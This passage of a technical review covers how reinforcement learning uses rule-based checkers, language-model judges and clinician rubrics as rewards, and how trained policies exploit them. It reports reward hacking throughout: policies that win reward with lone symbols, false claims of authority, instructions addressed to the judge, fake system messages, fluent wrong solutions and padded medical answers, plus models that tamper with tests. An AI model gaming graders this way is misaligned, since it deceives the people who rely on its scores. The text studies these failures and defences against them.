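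A Stanford course report by Ian Chen offers more direct support from Countdown, the number game that Khalifa and colleagues also used. Chen gave a bonus to valid expressions whose result came close to the target, and first-attempt accuracy improved. But this is a small student project, and a close result is an imperfect sign of a nearly correct expression, because an expression that equals 23 may look nothing like one that equals 24.

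Rewarding near misses did serious harm in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Their grader gave a near miss the same reward as the exact answer, so a policy that was already close could not get a higher reward by improving. Chen kept the reward for reaching the target and added a bonus for expressions that missed it.

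## Language models as answer checkers

A language model comparing two answers to a question can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, which a rule-based checker without unit conversion would miss. Developers therefore use language models as judges where fixed rules reject too many correct answers, or where nobody can write adequate rules. But a judge may accept a response that contains no answer, and a policy trained against it can learn to write such responses.

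### Kinds of judge

If a judge is given the reference answer, it only has to decide whether the two answers are equivalent. Without a reference, it has to work out whether the solution is right, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

Developers can prompt a general-purpose model to do either job, or they can train a model on examples of correct verdicts. Some judges write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, and researchers call these generative. Others, called discriminative, classify the response directly, for example by producing the single word "correct" or "incorrect". (Judges that mark a list of criteria one at a time are mostly for open-ended tasks.)

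In its January 2025 report on Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI compared a checker that returned only a score with one that reasoned first. It trained each on about 800,000 examples and gave each the question, the reference answer and the response. In manual spot checks, the score-only checker was right about 84.4% of the time and the reasoning checker 98.5%. Moonshot used the reasoning checker to train Kimi. However, spot checks measure accuracy on ordinary responses, and later experiments found that reasoning checkers can be easier to exploit.

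The main judges in those experiments were:

| Judge | Sees the reference | Trained to check answers | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | No | Yes |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General-Verifier | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xVerify | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in tests without references | No | No | No |

### Rules first, then a judge

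Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested rule-based checkers and judges on a fixed set of answers and then in training. The fixed set contained 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled each response by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

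About 99% or more of the answers that the three rule-based checkers accepted were correct. The simplest checker, which mainly compares strings, accepted 86% of correct answers on average, and the two that parse LaTeX accepted 92% and 93%. This share, called recall, was lower on harder problems and for stronger models, so the checkers could reject a larger share of correct answers as policies improve.

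A judge can recover some of the correct answers that rules reject, but replacing the rules with a judge may make grading worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on MATH-500 in which a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. By the formula for random errors, those error rates would leave 50% of the training signal, compared with 90% for the rule-based checker in the same test.

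Huang and colleagues therefore used both, in the same order as TinyV:

```
def grade(question, response, reference):
    answer = extract_final_answer(response)
    if rules_accept(answer, reference):
        return 1.0
    return 1.0 if judge_accepts(question, answer, reference) else 0.0
```

The first judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training in checking answers. On the DeepScaleR dataset, it recognised only 77% of correct answers alone, partly because small models can overthink simple cases. Math-Verify recognised 93.5%. Together they recognised 96.8%, but the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

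Averaged over the four datasets, the judge accepted about half of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, and nearly a third of the answers it accepted were wrong. The combined grader stayed accurate because only a small part of the responses went to the judge. The drawback in training is that any meaningless response the rules reject goes to the judge, which is more likely than the rules to accept it.

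To see whether the extra recall helped a policy, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Grader in training | Average score | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 0.3 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 15.3 |
| Math-Verify, then the untrained judge | 57.3 | 20.4 |
| Math-Verify, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 18.4 |
| Math-Verify, then the fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 17.8 |

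The untrained judge raised the average score by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. The largest gain, five points, was on AIME, where all the answers are whole numbers. A different answer format could have added little there, so the policy must have solved more problems. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so five points is about one and a half problems, and the gains on GSM8K and OlympiadBench were no more than half a point.

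Language model judges should help more where rule-based checkers do worse. On a dataset of general science questions, Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers. A policy trained on this dataset with Math-Verify alone scored 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while one trained with General-Verifier as a second check scored 45.0%.

### A more accurate judge that failed in training

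The fine-tuned judge in the last row of the table, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, was made from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Huang and colleagues sampled verdicts from the original model, kept those that agreed with GPT-4o, and trained the model on about 20,000 of them. The fine-tuned judge recovered 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49% before the training, and made fewer mistakes among the answers it accepted. It should therefore have been better than the original model.

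In training, the reward from this judge surged after about 450 steps. The researchers also used GPT-4o as an oracle to grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The oracle reward didn't rise with the judge's reward, and then it fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, which the judge marked as correct. The score of 55.6 comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the collapse that followed.

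The same thing happened on two other datasets. On a second mathematics collection, Skywork-OR1, the policy scored 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone. On the science questions, it scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, down from 36.4% before training.

Huang and colleagues then tested the judges with 13 kinds of deceptive response on 471 problems. These included empty symbols, unsupported claims that an answer was correct, and instructions addressed to the judge. The fine-tuned judge accepted false claims of authority 35.0% of the time, compared with 21.7% before fine-tuning. Other reasoning judges also failed often. The highest acceptance rate was 77.9%, for a small mathematics model given explanations that contained no solution.

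xVerify, which classifies answers directly, accepted none of the main patterns more than 1.1% of the time. When the researchers used its 3-billion-parameter version in training, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward. The policy's AIME accuracy reached 21.7% near the end of the run, slightly above the best result in the table.

A classifier may be harder to fool because it gives its verdict without first writing a long passage of reasoning that a deceptive response could influence. Training on a simple choice between correct and incorrect may also teach a model to ignore irrelevant wording. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the verdict's form, because xVerify also had different training data. Size is an unlikely explanation, since a version of xVerify with only half a billion parameters was just as hard to fool.

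Fine-tuning a reasoning judge doesn't always lead policies to exploit it when it is used to train them. General-Verifier, a fine-tuned model that reasons before its verdict, accepted some deceptive patterns more than 20% of the time, but the policies trained with it showed no sign of exploiting it. The untrained judge was also easy to fool in direct tests but wasn't exploited during policy training. So a developer can't tell from direct tests alone which of a judge's weaknesses a policy will exploit.

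### Master keys

Master keys are responses that a judge accepts whatever the question. Gupta and Joshi summarise work by Yulai Zhao and colleagues, who tried single symbols and stock phrases that usually open a solution, with no solution after them. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%. OpenAI's models did better, at 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for o1. GPT-4o's errors show that an oracle reward can also be wrong, though in the Hong Kong experiment GPT-4o evidently rejected most of what the training judge accepted.

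Policies can learn to produce these keys on their own during training. In one of Zhao and colleagues' training runs, more than 94% of the policy's responses became the same stock opening. In another study in the survey, Li and colleagues trained ten policies on MATH against a yes-or-no judge, and five collapsed, mostly into giving empty responses. This behavior became fixed within about 170 steps.

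Newer models can still accept deceptive answers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, with 14 deceptive patterns. It accepted one of them, a lone symbol, on 84.7% of problems, but almost never accepted the other 13. A second new model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems. A judge may therefore do well on many patterns and still fail badly on one that the test left out.

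### Which flaw a policy finds first

Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit. A flaw is exploitable only if the policy produces the pattern and the judge accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

```
exposure = responses per step × share with the pattern × judge's acceptance rate
```

Exposure is the number of wrongly rewarded responses to expect at each step when training begins. With 256 responses per step, two of their runs against the same judge started like this:

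| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | Explanation without a solution | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | Explanation without a solution | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 2 | Imitation of a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

In the first run, the judge was more likely to accept the second pattern, but the policy rarely produced it. In the second run, the policy produced the fake system message more often, but the judge usually rejected it. In both runs, the pattern with the higher exposure prevailed.

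In their main experiment, Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in 36 runs with seven judges. The policy exploited a flaw in 12 runs, and each time it first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in six runs, and the policy's habits alone identified it in two. The researchers recorded the exposure scores before training, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the outcome.

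Exposure also explains much of the Hong Kong result. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol as a correct answer on 63% of problems, while the untrained model it came from did so on 13%. In runs on hard problems that started from the same policy, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the untrained one in one of three. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%.

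However, the original policy almost never produced the patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses contained one, which would give an exposure below 0.03 even if the judge accepted all 19. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 was the first to take over a run. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of them with deceptive ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares among the patterns between runs. Three runs without planting showed no exploitation.

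Six further runs, including the two in the table, had only two planted patterns each, in 3% to 3.8% of the data. Exposure predicted the winner in all six. This level of contamination is more realistic, since Khalifa and colleagues found that bad examples making up 1.2% of the data were enough to make some models tamper with tests. But planted habits may still differ from those a model picks up by itself.

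No one planted anything in the Hong Kong runs. Those runs used a different policy and graded 8,192 responses per step instead of 256, so a rare pattern had more chances to appear. Each response also has a smaller share in the update when the batch is bigger, so the risk doesn't simply scale with batch size. Still, a threshold measured with 256 responses per step probably won't carry over to a large training run.

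### Why hard problems matter

All 12 cases of exploitation in the main experiment occurred on hard problems, which the original policy solved in one or two of eight attempts, rather than on easy ones, which it solved in five to seven. The judges accepted the deceptive patterns equally often on hard and easy problems, but an accepted response gets a larger advantage when most of its group fails. The advantage is +1.73 if the judge accepts two of eight responses and +0.77 if it accepts five.

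As in the arithmetic experiments, tricking the judge earns little extra reward once honest attempts usually succeed. Developers who choose hard problems to give the policy something to learn therefore also increase the extra reward from exploiting the judge's flaws.

Exposure predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. Once that pattern fills most of a group, another can replace it if the judge accepts the second pattern more often and the policy still produces it. This happened in six of the 46 runs. Patching one flaw may not help much. When Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the dominant pattern in two of the runs, the policy began exploiting another pattern only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

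A developer can make the same calculation before an expensive run. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting policy per set of problems, about 5% as many as in one of their training runs. But the calculation covers only patterns that someone has thought to look for, and the evidence comes from one small policy and problems with whole-number answers.

### Convincing solutions with wrong answers

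A judge without a reference answer can fail in a less obvious way. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on the school word problems in GSM8K. The judge was given the problem and the proposed solution and asked whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution with a score of 0.82 out of 1.

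Every step before the last is right, and the solution looks correct. A filter for empty or meaningless responses would let it through. Even the simplest checker would have rejected it if given the reference answer, because 31 does not match 41.

Wang tested 12 pairings of judge and policy. The table shows how five of them changed over 150 training steps, on 200 problems kept out of training:

| Judge | Policy | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
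|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, while accuracy stayed roughly flat or fell. With the two weakest judges in the table, the policy eventually gave almost no correct answers but got a nearly perfect score.

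A poor training recipe could also have kept accuracy flat, so Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward. The larger policy then gained 5.4 points, which suggests that the judges had prevented it from improving. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Its failure to improve under the better judges therefore can't be attributed to them, but the weaker judges probably did cause its collapse.

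Accuracy on the training responses would have been misleading. In one pairing, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 23 points when it sampled its answers at random, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose the most likely next token. It had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it was already likely to give. The same early rise appeared with the true reward, so it isn't a sign of exploitation, but a developer could easily mistake it for new ability.

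Better judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, Qwen2.5-7B accepted about half of them, while the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. Wang also asked whether the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how soon the policy starts exploiting the judge. Two comparisons chosen in advance went against that idea, but 12 pairings were too few to settle it.

The study is small, with two to four runs per pairing, one dataset, and judges that answered in a single word without reasoning first. Wang discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, carried out all the computations and prepared the manuscript under Wang's direction. The basic result agrees with earlier work that Wang cites, in which policies trained by self-play also became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

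### Stronger judges and retraining

Using a larger judge is the simplest remedy and usually helps within one model family, but size alone is a poor guide to choosing a judge. In Huang and colleagues' direct tests, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of deceptive responses on average, while the mathematics version of the same size accepted 12.0%. In Wang's experiments, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families also differed widely.

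Better accuracy also improves training less than a developer might expect. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In a separate study they describe, judges that were right 81% of the time or less made a policy worse than it was before training, while those that were right at least 92% of the time improved it.

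On open-ended tasks, a policy can learn to fool a judge even if the judge reasons. According to Gupta and Joshi, Yixin Liu and colleagues found that policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained with reasoning judges did well even with a more trusted judge, but partly because they had learned responses that fooled it too. A panel of judges may not help much, since models tend to make the same mistakes. In one test, nine leading judges provided about as much independent information as two.

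Developers can also retrain a judge on the responses that fooled it. Li and colleagues searched for short strings that flipped a judge's verdict, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the collapses that had occurred on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Zhao and colleagues used a simpler method, training the judge on solutions that they had cut off near the start and labelled incorrect. Acceptance of master keys fell to 0.1%, but they didn't test the new judge in reinforcement learning.

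A third option is to give the judge less influence over the reward. Cai and colleagues, also in the survey, sent only about 10% of the answers the rules rejected to a small judge. They used the judge's verdicts to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers, and corrected the training updates for that rate. With real checkers, this added 1.2 to 2.8 points over rules alone, similar to the gain from the Hong Kong design. No one has tested it against errors that a policy can exploit.

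### Penalising drift or steep gradients

Other remedies change the policy's training rather than the judge. GRPO's drift penalty can keep the policy near responses that the judge grades well, but it also limits what the policy can learn, and many developers now leave it out. None of the runs in the three studies of judges above used it, which may have made the judges easier to exploit.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a different penalty. They argue that a policy exploiting a judge often sits on a narrow peak of the reward. A strange piece of formatting may earn full marks, while a slightly different response with the same meaning earns nothing. A sound answer should keep its score when the wording changes a little. Their method therefore favours policies whose reward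 changes slowly:

```
maximise:  expected reward − γ · ‖gradient of the expected reward‖²
```

The gradient measures how sharply the expected reward changes with small changes in the model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the penalty's effect, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, then recomputes the gradient on the same responses and compares the two. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

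Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, with either fixed rules or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge as the grader. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. True accuracy after training, in percent, was:

| Training | 0.5B, rules | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, rules | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 20.7 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
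| Drift penalty | 44.2 | 24.2 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 41.0 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the larger policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and formatting tags, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. The drift penalty prevented this collapse, and the gradient penalty worked better still. But even the best run with the judge was less accurate than the unpenalised run with fixed rules, so fixed rules are the better choice for answers this simple.

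In the same research, Ackermann and colleagues propose a new explanation for resetting the reference model during training, as DeepSeek-AI did every 400 steps for R1-Zero. Resetting lets the policy move further from its starting point, but they found that weakening the drift penalty instead didn't work as well. In a summarisation task with a learned reward model, the gradient shrank late in each period between resets, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current output. They conclude that the resets also guide the policy towards flatter regions of the reward.

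Their mathematical argument assumes that responses vary continuously, as the movements of a robot arm do, but text doesn't. They also acknowledge that a judge could be wrong across broad, flat regions, and the penalty might then lead the policy into them. Wang's fluent solutions could be an example, since a judge that misses one wrong sum may miss it in many wordings. No one seems to have tried the penalty on judges without reference answers.

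### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

If there is a reference answer, a developer can do without both rules and judge. Two methods that Gupta and Joshi describe, VeriFree and RLPR, use the policy's own predictions. In VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, and the algorithm then measures how likely the policy would be to give the reference answer next:

```
reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)
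```

Suppose the policy has finished reasoning about the pictures and would answer 31 with probability 0.7 and 41, the correct answer, with probability 0.2. An exact-match grader would reward it in 20% of attempts. VeriFree gives a reward of 0.2 every time. The average reward is the same, but each reward no longer depends on which answer the policy samples. VeriFree also has no judge that a meaningless response could fool, and meaningless reasoning shouldn't make the correct answer more likely.

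The two rewards are equivalent only if the correct answer has a single written form. If the reference is 1/2 and the policy writes "1/2" with probability 0.5 and "0.5" with probability 0.4, it is right 90% of the time but earns a reward of 0.5. The method therefore brings back the false negatives of exact string matching. Adding equivalent forms to the reference helped only slightly.

RLPR averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. Multiplication penalizes long answers. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35 but an average of 0.9. Gupta and Joshi report that, on general questions, this average ranked a response humans had labelled correct above one they had labelled wrong about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a judge and 61% for a rule-based checker.

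Probability rewards still give too little credit to correct paraphrases, which matters most for the long answers that rules also handle badly. These methods are also difficult to compare, because papers have used different graders to evaluate the finished models and so have reported different scores for the same method.

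## Rubric scores from HealthBench to training

Medical advice rarely has a single correct wording that a checker could use as a reference. A response can be accurate but incomplete, or mostly helpful with one dangerous sentence. A rubric handles this by splitting the assessment into weighted criteria, each of which a judge marks as met or not met. Researchers first used such rubrics to compare finished models, and by mid-2025 they were also using the scores as rewards.

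### How HealthBench scores a response

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of criteria at about 48,000, all written by clinicians. Most criteria apply to one conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. A criterion has positive points if it describes something a good response should contain and negative points if it describes a mistake. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used these rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. The median summary had 12 criteria, and about 30% of all the criteria described something to avoid.

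The usual judge is GPT-4.1. Each request gives it the conversation, the response and one criterion, and it labels that criterion as met or not met. For a negative criterion, "met" means that the response made the mistake the criterion describes.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for a conversation's score:

```
score = points of all the criteria met / sum of the positive points
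```

Mistakes lower the numerator but not the denominator, so a response with enough of them scores below 0. A response that meets every positive criterion and makes no listed mistake scores 1.

### A four-criterion example

Suppose a user writes that one side of her father's face is drooping and he can't lift his arm. An invented rubric for this question could mark three responses as follows:

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B | Response C |
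|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance immediately | +8 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Says to note when the symptoms began | +4 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Explains that this may be a stroke | +4 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Recommends aspirin before a doctor has seen him | −6 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| **Score** | | 6/16 = 0.375 | 8/16 = 0.5 | 8/16 = 0.5 |

Response A loses six points because aspirin can make some strokes worse. Response C explains the danger and ties with B, even though it never says to call an ambulance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of weighted sums, since a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One remedy is to group criteria so that a response gets credit only if it meets the whole group.

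Negative scores cause another problem in training. A response that only recommended aspirin would score −0.375, but the standard training reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* raises any negative score to 0, so the harmful response ties with an empty one. Mahmoud and colleagues avoid this by also giving points for each mistake the response doesn't make and dividing by the sum of all the points' absolute values. Response A would get 12/22, an empty response 6/22, and the aspirin response 0/22. For a given prompt, this only shifts and rescales HealthBench's original score, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either.

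### Agreement with physicians

OpenAI tested the judge against physicians, who had marked 29,511 responses on the consensus criteria and given 60,896 grades in all. The usual measure of agreement is macro-F1. It combines two scores, one for each verdict:

```
F1(met)     = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)
F1(not met) = 2·TN / (2·TN + FP + FN)
macro-F1    = average of the two
```

TP counts the criteria that both the judge and the physician marked as met, and TN those that both marked as not met. FP counts those that only the judge marked as met, and FN those that only the physician did. *ClinConsensus* (2026) explains that macro-F1 is less sensitive than plain agreement to an imbalance between met and not-met verdicts. If the physician marks 80% of criteria as met, a judge that always answers "met" agrees 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

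*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, also tested the judges on 52 of the original English conversations. Their agreement with physicians was 0.667 to 0.674, slightly less than the 0.728 between physicians. This is a low standard, because physicians often disagree with each other. On the Japanese version, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. In training, scattered disagreements matter less than a consistent bias towards "met".

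### Turning a rubric into a reward

Hiring physicians to write a rubric for every training prompt is too expensive, so Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used language models instead. They gave GPT-4o about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini about as many science questions, each with a reference answer. The models wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question and sorted them into four categories.

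One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The question's rubric includes these criteria:

| Category | Weight | Criterion, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 1.0 | Applies the formula correctly |
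| Essential | 1.0 | Recommends about 150 milliequivalents |
| Important | 0.7 | Explains why the first dose is only a partial correction |
| Optional | 0.3 | Mentions that the test results indicate severe acidosis |
| Pitfall | 0.9 | Concerns the risks of correcting too quickly |

The full rubric has two more important criteria, so the weights add up to 5.3. A response that applied the formula, used the patient's data and interpreted the test result could earn 2.0 of the 5.3, or 38%, even if it recommended a dose five times too high.

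The pitfall criterion may be worded backwards. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls positively, so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. But in their published instructions, they tell the model to begin such criteria with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and this one begins "Does not mention the risks". Unless the researchers reworded it before training, a response would earn 0.9 for leaving out the warning.

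Another weakness appears in a science example that asks how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. The rubric copies the misspelling and gives credit for explaining what immulcifiers do, although the reference answer, a single sentence about boric acid, doesn't mention them.

### One overall rating or a weighted sum

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of getting a reward from a rubric. In the explicit method, the judge marks each criterion separately, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight. A developer can trace the resulting score back to individual criteria. In the implicit method, the judge receives the whole rubric with its category labels, combines the criteria itself, and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10.

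They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also trained it with ratings from a judge without a rubric, ratings from a judge that compared the response with a reference answer, and the same four general criteria for every prompt.

The implicit method did best overall. Its relative gains over the rating without a rubric were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, and it did slightly better than the comparison with a reference answer. The general criteria did worse than those written for each question, presumably because a criterion like "contains correct information" doesn't specify which information matters.

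The GPQA-Diamond result is the more independent evidence because the benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, which a program can mostly grade. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training responses and the HealthBench responses, so part of the larger gain on HealthBench may reflect the kind of response that model tends to score highly.

Rubrics also seemed to help weaker judges. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the reward, adding a rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the gain was only 0.1 points, so it doesn't shrink steadily as judges get larger.

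### Rubrics written without a reference answer

In a second experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. The scores were:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
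| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A model that writes a rubric without a reference answer has to rely on its own medical knowledge, so it can't write a criterion for a fact it doesn't know. Training on rubrics written without reference answers lowered the policy's score by 3.9 points. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference, but the difference in their table is only 0.3 points.

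The model-written rubrics did slightly better than the physicians' own, but this difference is probably noise, since a seemingly similar run in another experiment in the paper scored 37.2% instead of 35.9%. A stronger rubric writer can make up for some of the loss from having no reference answer, since GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2% without one.

Removing the pitfall criteria did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because a model has trouble predicting which mistakes another model will make. The criteria's confused wording could be another reason.

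### When the judge gives credit wrongly

A policy can get a high rubric score for a poor answer in two ways. The judge may mark a criterion wrongly, for instance by accepting "act fast" as advice to note when a stroke began. Or the judge may mark every criterion correctly while the response contains a serious error that the rubric doesn't cover, such as an invented drug dose.

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to separate these failures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts with model-written rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, scored the same responses against the same rubrics. Any gap between the training judge's scores and the panel's therefore came from how the models applied the criteria, not from the criteria themselves.

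On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. In 10.3% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini gave credit where the panel did not, and in another 6.8% it withheld credit that the panel gave.

During training, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria for which the judge had newly begun to give credit. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it. If the judge newly accepted 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejected 39, the rate was 39%. The medical results were:

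| Training judge | New credits that were wrong | HealthBench before | HealthBench at its peak | HealthBench at step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 21.4% | 29.3% | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 21.4% | 31.9% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By step 450, the policy had lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain. On science prompts, the share of wrong credits rose from 63% to 75%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same increase on medical prompts as the smaller one.

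Some of the rise from 39% to 65% may come from chance errors in the judge's verdicts rather than from the policy getting better at fooling the judge. Once the policy runs out of real improvements, these errors make up a larger share of the new credits. But chance errors alone wouldn't explain why the HealthBench score fell.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 53,447 cases from all their runs in which the weak judge wrongly gave credit. In 36.0% of them, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 34.6%, it gave credit for something the response implied but didn't state, and in 29.4%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as many. Splitting compound criteria would probably prevent some of these errors, although the researchers didn't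 test that.

They found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write responses, and compared the probability it gave those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward was still rising.

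In the same test, the untrained model could already score 0.75 out of 1 from the panel when its prompt included the criteria, compared with 0.25 without them. During training with the weak judge, the model's score without the criteria never rose above 0.38.

### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong judge largely solved the first problem, but the policy trained with it still got worse in important ways. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel models pairs of responses to 500 medical prompts, one from before training and one from after. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

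| Quality, without a rubric | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Responses had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average and contained more claims, including more false ones. The rubrics did little to discourage this. Criteria that required certain content made up 90.2% of their weight, and criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. During training, the share of content criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalty criteria it met fell slightly.

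A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every false statement it might contain. An extra paragraph can therefore raise the policy's score by meeting another criterion, but it seldom lowers the score. OpenAI's second medical grader had the same flaw, and o4-mini learned to pad its answers with extra treatments.

The 78.4% may overstate the decline. When judging without a rubric, the panel was instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter responses. The result also comes from one training run. In the same comparison on HealthBench prompts, the untrained model won only about 57% of those with a clear majority winner.

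### Tied scores

Even an accurate judge can give a policy little to learn from if many responses get the same score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use a group of eight responses with these rewards as an example:

```
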